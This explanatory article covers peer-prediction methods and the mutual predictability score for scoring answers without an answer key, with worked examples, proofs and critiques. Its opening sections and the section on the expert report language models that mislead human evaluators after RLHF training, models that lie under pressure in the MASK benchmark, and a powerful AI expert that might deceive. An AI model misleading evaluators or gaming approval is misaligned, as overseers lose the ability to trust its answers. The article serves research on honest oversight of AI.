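# Mutual predictability as a measure of truthfulness: scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

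## Judging answers without an answer key

Peer prediction is a family of methods for scoring answers when nobody can check them against a correct one. These methods compare each answer with those of other participants, who may be people or computer models. In one version, which measures mutual predictability, an answer scores well if reading it helps a third party predict another participant's answer. The idea developed in the early 2000s within mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested people do best by behaving as the rule-maker wants. Since 2024, researchers have also applied it to large language models.

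The methods are meant for cases without *ground truth*, an independently verified correct answer to check responses against. Some questions have no such answer outside the respondent's own mind. *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking people whether they prefer cats or dogs. In other cases a fact exists but the evaluator cannot observe it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of how often a product breaks down, which only its owners know. It also mentions outcomes that arrive too late to be used for rewards, and outcomes that the raters themselves control. For example, an admissions committee member with a veto can always make her own low rating come true.

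Another reason is the effort of checking. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, look at platforms where strangers label images for small payments, and at online courses whose students grade one another. Checking every judgement would take as much work as making them all again. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider even random spot checks very wasteful at the scale needed to create the right incentives.

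Other questions are beyond the evaluator's ability. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) starts from this case, in which a language model that reasons better than its overseers can exploit their mistakes.

### Where direct grading fails

When there is no answer key, the obvious remedy is to use a grader. For language models, the grader is often a second language model, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. Graders who can solve the problem compare the answer with their own solution. Otherwise they have to rely on signs such as a confident tone or an argument without visible gaps, and an answerer who knows more than they do can give a wrong answer those same signs. Training on the grader's approval makes this worse, because it rewards a convincing error as much as a correct answer.

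*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment on this effect. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of. This training made the model's outputs more convincing to human evaluators but no better at the task. On programming problems, the evaluators' error rate in judging whether programs were correct rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, where random guessing would give 50%. The models are old by now, but training newer models on human approval creates the same incentive.

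Model judges have a similar weakness. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala in which judges without a reference answer tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding judges helps only up to a point, because averaging cannot remove an error they all share. Rating the judges' ratings doesn't help much either. The news site Slashdot once had "meta-moderators" who rated other users' ratings, but Miller and colleagues object that this merely moves the problem up one level, because someone now has to motivate the meta-moderators to rate honestly.

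### The rolling circle

Qiu and colleagues introduce the alternative with a puzzle in their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many full turns does the smaller circle make?

A small circle rolling around a circle with three times its radius turns 4 times, although the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the two radii. If the large circle's rim were a straight line, the small circle would turn three times while rolling along it. Bending that line back into a closed loop adds one more turn. According to the slides, the problem appeared in the SAT, the American college admission test, in 1982, and the person who set it got the answer wrong, so even an official answer key can be mistaken.

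Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, gave the same problem to students at top universities. Of 217 answers, 134 were "3" and only 16 were "4", the correct answer. A majority vote would pick the wrong answer, and a grader who believed the answer was 3 would mark down the students who got it right.

Kong and colleagues asked every student for both an answer and a guess at what somebody else would answer, then ranked the answers by who could predict whom. A student who sees why the answer is 4 has probably considered 3 first and can guess that most people stopped there, while a student who answers 3 is unlikely to guess that others say 4. The procedure ranked 4 first without any information about geometry or about which students were good at it. This one-way pattern of prediction is an assumption about how people think, and it has exceptions. Somebody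 may reach 4 directly and never notice the tempting mistake, so Kong and colleagues do not require better-informed people to predict every kind of error.

A layperson can compare how well informed two people seem without understanding either one's answer. Each person guesses the other's answer, and if Alice guesses Bob's correctly but Bob fails to guess hers, the layperson rates Alice as better informed. The test relies on both of them being honest. If Alice earns a reward for predicting Bob and for being hard to predict, her best strategy is to predict Bob carefully and answer the actual question at random.

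The fix in the slides is to stop asking for separate guesses. Alice and Bob only answer the question. A third person, Carol, uses Alice's answer to predict Bob's, and Alice's reward depends on how much her answer helped. Alice now earns nothing on average for a random answer, because it doesn't help Carol predict Bob's answer.

Alice and Bob are *participants*, people or models whose answers receive scores. In this round Alice, who wrote "4", is the *source*, the participant whose answer is being scored. Bob, who wrote "3", is the *target*, the participant whose answer the expert tries to predict. Carol is the *expert*, who assigns probabilities to the target's answer. She might give Bob's "3" a probability of 50% before reading Alice's answer and 60% afterwards. Despite the name, the expert may know less than the participants. A participant's *private signal* is what she believes or has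 observed before she reports anything, such as Alice's conclusion that the circle turns four times. The *mutual predictability score* is the rise in the log-probability that the expert gives to the target's answer after seeing the source's.

### Agreement, honesty, accuracy and informativeness

A high score means that an answer predicts the other answers well, but such an answer can still be false.

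Agreement with the majority means only that most others gave the same answer, and on the circle problem the majority was wrong. An answer is *honest* if it reports the participant's private signal and *accurate* if it matches the facts. Suppose the correct answer is 4 and a student believes it is 3. If she writes "3", her answer is honest but inaccurate. If she copies "4" from her neighbour, it is accurate but dishonest.

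*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty in language models separately from accuracy. The test first establishes a model's belief about a fact by asking about it neutrally, several times and from different angles. A sample question on Scale Labs' *MASK* page asks whether there are living woolly mammoths in the San Diego Zoo. The test then gives the model a task, such as drafting a press statement, in which it has a reason to say something false. Comparing the statement with the belief measures honesty, and comparing the belief with ground truth measures accuracy.

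Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). These models are from an earlier generation, dating from early 2025 or before, but the results show that a test of knowledge cannot replace a test of honesty.

Ren and colleagues count only outright falsehoods as lies, not what a model withholds. Peer prediction also covers withholding, which it treats as a matter of informativeness. An answer is *informative* if it reveals much about the question. A student who has worked out 4 and writes "more than two" is honest and accurate but withholds most of what she knows. Someone who always gives the opposite of the yes-or-no answer she believes is dishonest but still informative to anyone who knows her habit.

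Peer prediction tries to reward honesty and informativeness directly. Accuracy depends on how reliable the participants' private signals are. If every participant sincerely believes the same wrong answer, honest reporting will produce unanimous agreement on it.

### From matching answers to predicting text

The simplest way to score answers without a key is to pay two people whenever their answers match. Kamble and colleagues point out that people then tend to move towards the answer they expect to be popular. Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so if she is paid for matching the next buyer's answer, she will not report her complaint.

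In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no participant can expect to gain by deviating alone. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, because no driver gains by being the only one to switch to the left. When participants are paid for matching each other's reports, everyone always reporting a good experience is also an equilibrium. It is an *uninformative equilibrium* because the reports would be the same whatever the seller was like.

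In a 2002 working paper, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed scoring each buyer's report by how well it predicts a later buyer's report. Miller and colleagues published the developed method in *Management Science* in 2005. The method uses the *log scoring rule*, a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this rule, a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 70% does best on average by saying 70%.

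In their worked example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience 85% of the time with a high-quality product and 45% of the time with a low-quality one. A buyer who had a bad experience should think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will report a good one, so under payment for matching she would lie and say "good". Under the peer-prediction method, the organiser uses her report to forecast the next buyer's. The forecast chance of a "good" report is 54% if she reports "bad" and 71% if she reports "good". Her payment is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next buyer's actual report. If the next buyer is honest, she earns −0.69 on average by reporting "bad" and −0.75 by reporting "good", so she does better by telling the truth even though she expects to be in the minority.

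The calculation assumes a *common prior*, meaning that all parties hold the same beliefs about how everyone's signals are related. In the example, everyone agrees that one bad experience lowers the chance of a good one for the next buyer from 65% to 54%. The organiser must also know these figures. The method also doesn't rule out the uninformative equilibrium, in which every buyer says "good" regardless of experience. Each buyer then earns the logarithm of 0.71, about −0.34, which is more than the average of about −0.63 they earn when everyone is honest.

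Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum of 2004 removed the need for the organiser to know the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and estimates how many others will choose each possible answer. One part of the score rewards accurate estimates. The other rewards answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted and penalises those that are less common.

This favours honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. In the last example, a buyer who had a bad experience expects 46% of the others to have had one too, while a buyer who had a good experience expects only 29% to have had a bad one. The group's average estimate must fall between the two figures. The dissatisfied buyer therefore expects "bad" to be more common than the group predicts and "good" to be less common, so she expects to do better by answering honestly. Because the method compares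 the frequency of answers with predictions rather than facts, it can handle pure matters of taste. *Collective Revelation* gives the example of choosing between red and white wine.

When everyone is honest, respondents earn at least as much in total as in any other equilibrium. But Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) point out in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* that Prelec's proof assumes an unlimited number of respondents. The extra estimates are also a burden. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) doubt that designs that require them will be widely adopted, because people reason badly about probabilities.

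Dasgupta and Ghosh found a method that asks people only for their answers, but it needs many similar questions, each with two possible answers. Two people earn a point if they agree on the same question and lose a point if one person's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question. The subtraction removes the agreement that would have occurred anyway. If both people always say "yes", they gain one point and lose it again, so they end with zero.

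In a numerical example from Shnayder and colleagues, two people receive the same signal on a question 70% of the time, while their signals on unrelated questions match by chance about 50% of the time. The difference gives honest reports an average of about 0.2 points per scored question.

Kong and Schoenebeck showed that these methods, though they look quite different, all in effect reward some measure of *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two honest witnesses always give the same answer to a question that is equally likely to go either way. Hearing one answer removes one bit of uncertainty about the other, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If both witnesses say "yes" whatever they saw, they agree just as often, but the mutual information is zero.

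All these designs suit answers from a short list, where an organiser can count or calculate how often one answer accompanies another. Counting doesn't work for free text, because two people almost never write the same paragraph. But a language model can assign a probability to any passage given the text before it, so it can take Carol's place and estimate how likely Bob's paragraph is, with and without Alice's as preceding text. Lu and colleagues brought language models into peer prediction in 2024 to score peer reviews. Qiu and colleagues took the arrangement of source, target and expert from a 2023 design by Schoenebeck and Yu, and used the resulting scores to rank and train language models.

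## How the score works and why honest, informative answers earn the most

Written as a formula, the mutual predictability score compares the expert's two predictions of the target's answer:

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The vertical bar means "given". The expert makes the prediction in the second term from the question alone, before reading the source's answer. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and a score of 1 means that the source's answer doubled the probability of the target's answer. In the circle puzzle, Carol raised the probability of Bob's "3" from 50% to 60% after reading Alice's "4", so Alice earned about 0.26 bits. An answer scores zero if it leaves the probability of the target's answer unchanged, and below zero if it lowers that probability.

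Qiu and colleagues make this comparison for every pair of participants, in both directions, with every expert. With four participants and one expert, this takes twelve rounds. The printed algorithm also pairs each participant with itself, but the proof omits those rounds because they would only measure how well an answer predicts its own copy. A participant's total is the sum of its scores as a source, over all targets and experts. The target earns nothing in a round, but each participant gives only one answer, which is used in both roles.

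The expert has a score too, the sum of the two logarithms:

expert's score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) + log P(target's answer)

This applies the log scoring rule to both predictions, so the expert does best by stating its real probabilities both times.

### One round, step by step

Suppose Alice and Bob each investigate a yes-or-no question whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Each gets it right 80% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, so whichever answer is correct, a mistake by Alice doesn't change the chance that Bob makes one. They are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. Carol knows these figures but not the answer.

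1. Alice and Bob answer separately, without seeing each other's answers. Alice says "yes".
2. Carol predicts Bob's answer without having seen Alice's. She gives "yes" and "no" 50% each.
3. Carol reads Alice's "yes" and predicts again, now giving Bob's "yes" 68% and his "no" 32%.
4. The organiser opens Bob's answer. If it is "yes", Alice earns log₂(0.68/0.50), or +0.444 bits. If it is "no", she earns log₂(0.32/0.50), or −0.644 bits.
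5. Alice and Bob swap roles, and Carol predicts Alice's answer with and without Bob's.

If Alice answers honestly, she agrees with Bob 68% of the time, so her average score is 0.68 × 0.444 − 0.32 × 0.644 = 0.096 bits. Disagreement subtracts more than agreement adds, so anyone who matches Bob less than about 59% of the time has a negative average score.

Suppose Alice starts giving the opposite of what she believes, while Carol still assumes she is honest. Alice now agrees with Bob only 32% of the time, and her score averages −0.296. If she instead says "yes" to everything, she agrees with him half the time and her score averages −0.100.

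Carol's score averages −1 bit for the first prediction and −0.904 for the second. If she exaggerated and claimed 90% confidence that Bob would agree with Alice, the second figure would fall to −1.166. Her score adds the two logarithms because, if she earned the difference as Alice does, she could profit from making the first prediction badly. She could announce each time that Bob was 99% likely to say "no", predict properly only after reading Alice's answer, and average about 2.4 bits instead of the 0.096 she would earn by making both predictions honestly.

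With language models the steps are the same, but the answers are whole passages and an expert model takes Carol's role. Qiu and colleagues give the expert a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions independently. The prompt contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, so the expert can learn how Bob tends to answer and how his answers relate to Alice's. A fourth question follows, with Alice's answer and a blank for Bob's.

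The expert is a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program feeds in Bob's actual answer token by token and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the expert gave those tokens. It then repeats the calculation with a second prompt containing the same questions but only Bob's earlier answers. Alice's score is the first total minus the second.

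### Better-informed sources

If Alice is right 95% of the time while Bob stays at 80%, they agree 77% of the time. Carol, who knows how reliable Alice is, gives her answer more weight, and Alice's average score rises from 0.096 to 0.222 bits.

Bob's average also rises to 0.222, although he knows no more than before. Qiu and colleagues explain their method with a one-way pattern like the one in the circle puzzle, in which a better-informed source helps the expert predict a less-informed target but not the other way round. When the expert's probabilities are right, however, the average score is the same in both directions, because it equals the mutual information between the two answers, which is symmetric.

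A third participant breaks the tie. Suppose Dan, like Bob, is right 80% of the time. Alice earns 0.222 with either Bob or Dan as the target, while Bob earns 0.222 with Alice and 0.096 with Dan, an average of 0.159. Alice therefore comes out ahead when scores are added up over several targets.

A third participant also helps the scores show who lied. If Alice, Bob and Dan are each right 80% of the time, and only Alice flips her answers while Carol assumes everyone is honest, Alice averages −0.296. Bob loses too, because Carol uses his answers to predict Alice's flipped ones, but his round with Dan raises his average to −0.100. With only Alice and Bob, both would average −0.296, and the scores could not show which of them had lied.

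### Why a separate expert makes the predictions

Without Carol, the design in the slides by Qiu and colleagues rewarded Alice and Bob both for predicting each other and for being hard to predict, so they scored highest by predicting carefully and answering at random. The yes-or-no example shows how much higher they scored this way.

Suppose Alice's payment is the log score of her prediction of Bob's answer minus the log score of his prediction of hers. If both answer honestly, each prediction scores −0.904 on average, so Alice's average payment is zero. If she tosses a coin for her answer instead, she still knows what she really thinks, so her prediction of Bob is as good as before. Bob still expects an honest answer from her, so his prediction averages −1.100 and her average payment rises to 0.196. Even if he finds out about the coin and predicts "yes" and "no" at 50% each, he scores −1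 and she still averages 0.096.

This design fails because the prediction and the answer are separate reports, and a participant can be honest in one and careless in the other. Once Carol makes the predictions, Alice earns less by flipping a coin than the 0.096 she would earn by answering honestly. She averages −0.100 if Carol believes she is honest, and zero if Carol knows about the coin.

Neither Alice nor Bob could do Carol's job in their own round, because Bob could choose his answer to fit his prediction, and Alice would again be giving a prediction and an answer separately. Carol must also be honest. According to the slides, the interpreter should be trustworthy, but a powerful AI in this role might not be. The proposed solution is to reward Carol for accurate predictions. Qiu and colleagues did not need this reward in their experiments because they used small models as experts, which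 they considered unlikely to deceive.

The same person can be the expert in one round and a participant in another. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) suggests that three people could take turns in all three roles. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) proposes a version for scientific conferences. At least three reviewers score each paper on criteria such as novelty and correctness. Each reviewer then predicts a second reviewer's score on one criterion, sees a third reviewer's score on it, and revises the prediction. Reviewers earn credits for accurate predictions and for giving scores that help a colleague predict. They can spend the credits on having their own papers reviewed.

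### What it costs to deviate alone

The proof that honest answers score best has two steps. The first holds everyone else's behaviour fixed while Alice looks for a strategy that scores higher than reporting her private signal. Bob answers honestly, and Carol states her real probabilities, assuming that Alice is honest too.

Carol makes her first prediction before reading Alice's answer, so Alice's answer can affect only the second prediction's term in the score.

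When Alice believes "yes", Bob will say "yes" with probability 68% and "no" with probability 32%. An honest report leads Carol to exactly these figures. A false report leads her to 32% and 68%, and Alice loses the difference in average log score. This loss is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how much worse a forecaster does, on average, by using probabilities Q when the real ones are P:

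KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x. In the example it is 0.68 × log₂(0.68/0.32) + 0.32 × log₂(0.32/0.68), or about 0.391 bits. Apart from rounding, this is the difference between Alice's average score when she is honest (0.096) and when she flips every answer (−0.296). If she always says "yes", she misleads Carol only on the half of the questions where she believes "no", so she loses half as much.

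The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical. This is because the logarithm rises ever more slowly, so the average of the logarithms of some numbers cannot exceed the logarithm of their average. The ratios Q(x)/P(x), weighted by P, average at most 1, so the average of their logarithms is at most log 1 = 0. The divergence is that average of logarithms with the sign reversed.

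The argument also holds for other numbers and for more than two answers. Whatever rule Alice uses to turn beliefs into reports, her loss with each target and each expert is an average of such divergences. These are never negative, so her total loss isn't either. If she picks between rules at random, her loss is the average of theirs. The expert also does best by being honest, for the same reason: stating Q while believing P loses KL(P ‖ Q).

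Schoenebeck and Yu prove a stronger version, in which a source who alone deviates from honest reporting always lowers its expected score. Their proof requires that any two different signals sometimes lead the expert to different predictions. If Alice distinguishes "yes, I read it" from "yes, somebody told me", but the distinction doesn't help predict Bob's answer, she can report one in place of the other without lowering her expected score. Qiu and colleagues do not impose this condition, so their proof shows only that Alice cannot gain by deviating.

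### Why no other equilibrium pays participants more

The first step shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but another equilibrium might earn a higher score. In any equilibrium the expert also does as well as possible, by interpreting answers according to how participants actually behave. If Alice always says "yes", Carol, the expert, knows this and ignores her. The second step therefore compares scores from an expert who takes everyone's behavior into account.

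Kong and Schoenebeck prove that such an expert's average log-score gain equals the mutual information between the two reports. In the example, Carol begins with 1 bit of uncertainty about Bob's answer and has 0.904 bits left after reading an honest answer from Alice. Alice earns the difference, 0.096 bits.

The *data processing inequality* is the theorem that processing a signal cannot increase its mutual information with something else. It holds because the information Alice's signal gives about Bob's answer equals the information her report gives, plus whatever the signal would add for someone who had already read the report. That second amount cannot be negative, so the report never gives more information than the signal, whether Alice processes the signal by lying, withholding, exaggerating or tossing coins.

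Suppose Alice answers honestly on half the questions and tosses a coin on the rest, without saying which are which. She matches Bob 59% of the time, and even if Carol knows about this habit, Alice earns an average of only 0.023 bits. If Bob does the same, the average falls to about 0.006 bits. The inequality applies once to Alice's processing and once to Bob's.

| How Alice answers | Matches with Bob | Average score if Carol assumes honesty | Average score if Carol knows the habit |
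|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 68% | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Honestly on half, coin toss on the rest | 59% | −0.002 | 0.023 |
| Always "yes" | 50% | −0.100 | 0 |
| Coin toss on everything | 50% | −0.100 | 0 |
| Always the opposite of her belief | 32% | −0.296 | 0.096 |

The highest figure in the table is 0.096, but honesty is not the only way to reach it. Alice also reaches it in the last row, where she always says the opposite of her honest answer, because anyone who knows her habit learns as much from her as if she were honest. This is called a permutation strategy, and with such strategies participants can do equally well together without being honest.

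The inequality also explains why the method rewards informative answers as well as truthful ones. A vague answer is a processed version of a precise belief, so it cannot reveal more about the other answers than the belief does, and it usually reveals less. However, the method rewards only information that helps predict what others will say. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that Alice has no incentive to report something that only she knows and that is unrelated to anyone else's answer.

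### The theorem and the payment rule behind it

Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues combines the two steps. It assumes that there is a common prior over the participants' personal answers and that each participant and expert receives its average score as payment. Under these assumptions, it is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* for every participant to report its personal answer honestly and for every expert to report its real probabilities. This is the form of equilibrium for games in which players hold private information and work out their expectations from it. No other equilibrium gives any participant or expert a higher expected payment.

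The organiser doesn't need to know the common prior, because the expert supplies the probabilities. The theorem needs only a finite set of possible answers, such as all texts of up to about a thousand characters, so it isn't limited to multiple-choice questions. Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption of a common prior for large, varied groups.

Qiu and colleagues describe Theorem 1 as a classical result and credit it to Schoenebeck and Yu, whose mechanism has one source, one target and one expert. Their example is three friends watching a political debate. One judges the speakers by description and argument, another by argument and presentation, and the third by description and presentation. Their verdicts differ systematically but are still related, which is all the mechanism requires. The organiser randomly decides which of two friends is the source and which is the target. The third friend is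 the expert, who has her own verdict and predicts the target's verdict before and after learning the source's.

The expert earns the sum of the two log scores and the target earns nothing, as in the later version. The source's payment is different:

source's payment = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − 3 × log P(target's answer)

The 3 makes the payments to all three participants add up to twice the log-score gain. It does not affect the source's incentives, because the source cannot influence the first prediction. In the yes-or-no example, an honest Alice would average 2.096 and Carol −1.904, for a total of 0.191, which is twice the mutual information before rounding. If everybody always said "yes", Carol would predict this with certainty, so every logarithm and the total payment would be zero. By the data processing inequality, no equilibrium has a higher total payment than the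 honest one. Schoenebeck and Yu show that the honest total is strictly higher than any other, except where participants only relabel their answers.

Qiu and colleagues extended the mechanism to any number of participants and experts, and they replaced the 3 with a 1. They say this makes the score more stable for evaluation. The term this removes, minus twice log P(target's answer), depends on how surprising the target's wording is, not on what the source wrote. For a long answer it can amount to hundreds of bits, which would obscure the differences between sources.

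The change removes the guarantee about total payment. With the 1, honest Alice averages 0.096 and Carol still averages −1.904, for a total of −1.809. If everybody always says "yes", the total rises to zero. Carol gains most, because she gets her best possible score when the target is perfectly predictable. The theorem states that "any agent" receives the highest payment, but the proof covers only participants, and the claim fails for experts in this example. This does little harm while the expert is a fixed model that nobody trains on its score, but it would matter if developers trained experts and participants together.

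### The same quantity in earlier mechanisms

Kong and Schoenebeck generalize the argument by paying each participant the mutual information between her report and that of a randomly chosen peer. Several measures of mutual information work, but each must treat the two reports alike, never be negative, be zero for unrelated reports, and never increase when somebody processes a report. Under such a payment, no strategy earns a participant more than honesty, whatever the others do.

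An organiser with one answer from each person cannot apply the recipe directly, because mutual information depends on the probabilities behind the reports, which the organiser cannot observe. A working mechanism needs a payment that the organiser can calculate and that equals the mutual information on average. Kong and Schoenebeck show that the earlier designs all use such a payment, at least for honest participants.

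Dasgupta and Ghosh's method for batches of yes-or-no questions adds points when two people's answers to the same question match and subtracts points when their answers to different questions match. Alice and Bob's answers match on 68% of shared questions, and their answers to different questions match 50% of the time by chance, so each would average 0.18 points. This is half the *total variation distance* between how often each pair of answers occurs and how often it would occur by chance. Both answer "yes" 34% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The other three combinations also differ from chance by nine percentage points each, so the four differences add up to a distance of 0.36.

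Miller and colleagues' method pays a buyer the log score of a forecast based on her report. Kong and Schoenebeck subtract the log score of the forecast the organiser would have made without her report. She cannot influence the subtracted amount, so her incentives stay the same, but the average honest payment becomes the mutual information between two buyers' reports. In the product example from the previous section, where the overall chance of a good experience is 65%, this is only about 0.015 with natural logarithms.

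The subtraction doesn't remove that method's uninformative equilibrium. If every buyer says "good", the organiser still raises the forecast from 65% to 71% as though the reports were informative, and each buyer earns about 0.09, six times as much as for honesty. The organiser calculates the forecast from fixed figures and cannot adjust it to how buyers actually report. An expert who knew that everyone says "good" would predict "good" with certainty before and after seeing a report, and the buyers would earn nothing.

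Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum solves this by getting its forecasts from the respondents, who can allow for each other's behaviour. Suppose an unlimited crowd answers the yes-or-no question, and each person is right 80% of the time. The share of "yes" answers will be either 80% or 20%. One part of the score rewards unexpectedly common answers by comparing this share with another respondent's estimate of it. Honest respondents average 0.182 bits on this part, which is the mutual information between one person's answer and the crowd's, given what the other respondent knew.

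The part of the score that rewards accurate estimates averages −0.182, so with equal weights the two parts would cancel out. Prelec gives this part less weight than the other, which makes the total score highest when everyone is honest.

Schoenebeck and Yu fit the Bayesian Truth Serum into their scheme by rewarding the target, Bob, instead of the source. One respondent's estimate is the first prediction of Bob's answer, the crowd's actual answers provide the second, and Bob earns the improvement. This works because the log-score gain is symmetric between source and target. Schoenebeck and Yu construct a case in which the target does better by lying under the Brier score, another common rule, which is based on squared probabilities. A source would still have reason to be honest under that rule, but the honest equilibrium might no longer have the highest total payment.

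### Belief and correctness

Neither the formula nor the proof uses the correct answer. The common prior in Theorem 1 covers only what the participants personally believe, so the theorem shows that the score rewards them for reporting what they believe, whether or not it is correct.

The example shows this even though both participants usually know the answer. In 16% of rounds, Alice is right and Bob is wrong, and she loses 0.644 bits for her correct answer. In 4% of rounds, both are wrong, and she earns 0.444 bits for a false answer. On average, she earns 0.226 bits when she is right and loses 0.426 when she is wrong, but only because Bob is usually right.

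Suppose instead that Alice and Bob are answering a trick question, and each gets it wrong 80% of the time, again independently. Both are wrong 64% of the time and both are right 4% of the time, so they still agree 68% of the time. Carol's probabilities and every score in the table stay the same. Honest reporting still averages 0.096 bits and remains the best strategy, although most of the answers are now false.

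A newcomer who always knew the correct answer would match Bob only 20% of the time. If Carol thought the newcomer was a typical participant, the newcomer would average −0.426 bits. If Carol knew that the newcomer was reliable and that Bob tended to fall for the trick, she would predict the opposite answer from Bob, and the newcomer would average 0.278 bits, nearly three times as much as Alice. In the circle puzzle, "4" can help predict "3" in the same way if the expert knows the usual mistake.

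## What the guarantee assumes about participants and the expert

The newcomer who always knew the correct answer lost points if Carol thought they were a typical participant, and gained points if she knew they were not. Theorem 1 rules out such misunderstandings by assuming a common prior. It also assumes that the expert reports its probabilities accurately and that participants care only about their average score. The scoring can reward truthful answers only if the participants' private signals are related to each other.

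### Different beliefs about other people

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this probably also knows what most people will say, and may answer "Florida" if her pay depends on how her answer compares with theirs.

Under the mutual predictability score, Alice's best answer depends on how Carol makes her predictions. Suppose Alice knows that the answer is Maine and thinks there is an 80% chance that Bob will say "Florida" and a 20% chance that he will say "Maine". Carol doesn't realise that the question is a trap, and she expects people to agree. If she reads "Florida" from Alice, she predicts a 90% chance that Bob will also say "Florida". If she reads "Maine", she predicts a 60% chance that he will also say "Maine". Alice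 can expect Carol's second prediction to score −0.786 bits if she writes "Florida" and −1.205 bits if she writes "Maine", so she gains about 0.42 bits by lying.

If Carol knew what Alice knows, she would still assign an 80% probability to Bob answering "Florida" after reading "Maine". The honest answer would then score −0.722 bits, and Alice would have no reason to lie. Being in the minority does not lower her score as long as the expert understands what a minority answer implies about the others.

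Qiu and colleagues call the common prior unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method in practice. People have different life experiences, and developers train models on different data.

### A large pool in place of a common prior

Under Theorem 2 of Qiu and colleagues, every participant and expert can hold a different prior, provided that all the priors are drawn independently from the same population of possible priors. The theorem applies to Algorithm 2, a variant of the scoring procedure that averages the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm. If the pool is large enough, honest reporting is an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can expect to gain more than a small tolerance by deviating alone. Lying to exploit one expert's odd beliefs has little effect on an average over hundreds of experts.

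The required size depends on two constants, I₀ and L₀. I₀ is the most that one participant's answer can raise or lower the log-probability of another's under any prior, so it is also the largest possible gain or loss in a single comparison. In the yes-or-no example it is 0.644 bits, the amount Alice loses when Bob disagrees with her. L₀ is the largest difference between the log-probabilities that two people's priors give to the same answer from the same participant.

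With m experts and n participants, the theorem requires

m, n ≥ [16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ]

Here ε is the tolerance, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The table uses natural logarithms and δ = 0.05. Its last column replaces ε with ε², for reasons given below.

| Possible answers | I₀ + L₀ | Tolerance | Participants needed, and as many experts | Same, with the tolerance squared |
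|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 5 | 0.5 | about 720 | about 1,470 |
| Texts of up to 1,024 ASCII characters | 1 | 0.1 | about 800,000 | about 8 million |

The tolerance is squared in the proof but not in the theorem. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random values is likely to be from its expected value. The sample sizes it gives normally grow with the inverse square of the tolerance. A comparable bound in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) also has the tolerance squared, so the larger figures are probably closer to what the argument supports.

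Even these figures depend on generous choices. A tolerance of 0.5 in natural logarithms is about 0.72 bits, but in the yes-or-no example Alice loses only 0.391 bits by flipping every answer, so a guarantee that she cannot gain more than 0.72 bits by lying hardly matters. For free text, a sum of 1 for the two constants is very optimistic. If two language models differ by 0.1 per token in the log-probabilities they give to a 300-token answer, L₀ is already 30. Qiu and colleagues used only a handful of participants and experts in their experiments. The theorem doesn't guarantee honesty at that scale, though it gives some reason to expect larger pools to help.

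A large pool of experts also can't remove the incentive to misreport that a participant's own beliefs may create. Suppose 90% of people think that two answers to a yes-or-no question agree 68% of the time, while 10% think they agree only 32% of the time. Adding more experts leaves their average probability of agreement at about 64%. If Alice belongs to the 10% and believes "yes", she expects Bob to say "no", so she expects to gain 0.31 bits by saying "no" too. The theorem can still hold because its guarantee is *ex ante*, and the proof averages over the priors that participants might have. Unlike Theorem 1, Theorem 2 also doesn't guarantee that honest reporting scores at least as high as every other equilibrium.

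### An expert with the wrong probabilities

An expert is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Suppose Carol is overconfident in the yes-or-no example and gives a 90% probability that Bob agrees with Alice, instead of 68%. An honest Alice then averages −0.166 bits instead of 0.096. She would do even worse by flipping her answers, but she would score zero if she could write "I can't tell" and leave Carol's prediction at 50%. With an overconfident expert, participants can therefore score higher by withholding information, even though the score should reward informative answers.

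An expert can also be right on average but wrong about a particular question. Schoenebeck and Yu discuss replacing the human expert with a learning algorithm and give the example of two people who agree about dramas but always disagree about comedies. An algorithm given only their ratings, and not which film each rating is for, cannot learn this pattern. If it were trained mostly on dramas, it would predict agreement on a comedy too, and an honest rating would lower the source's score. They suggest giving the algorithm the films as input.

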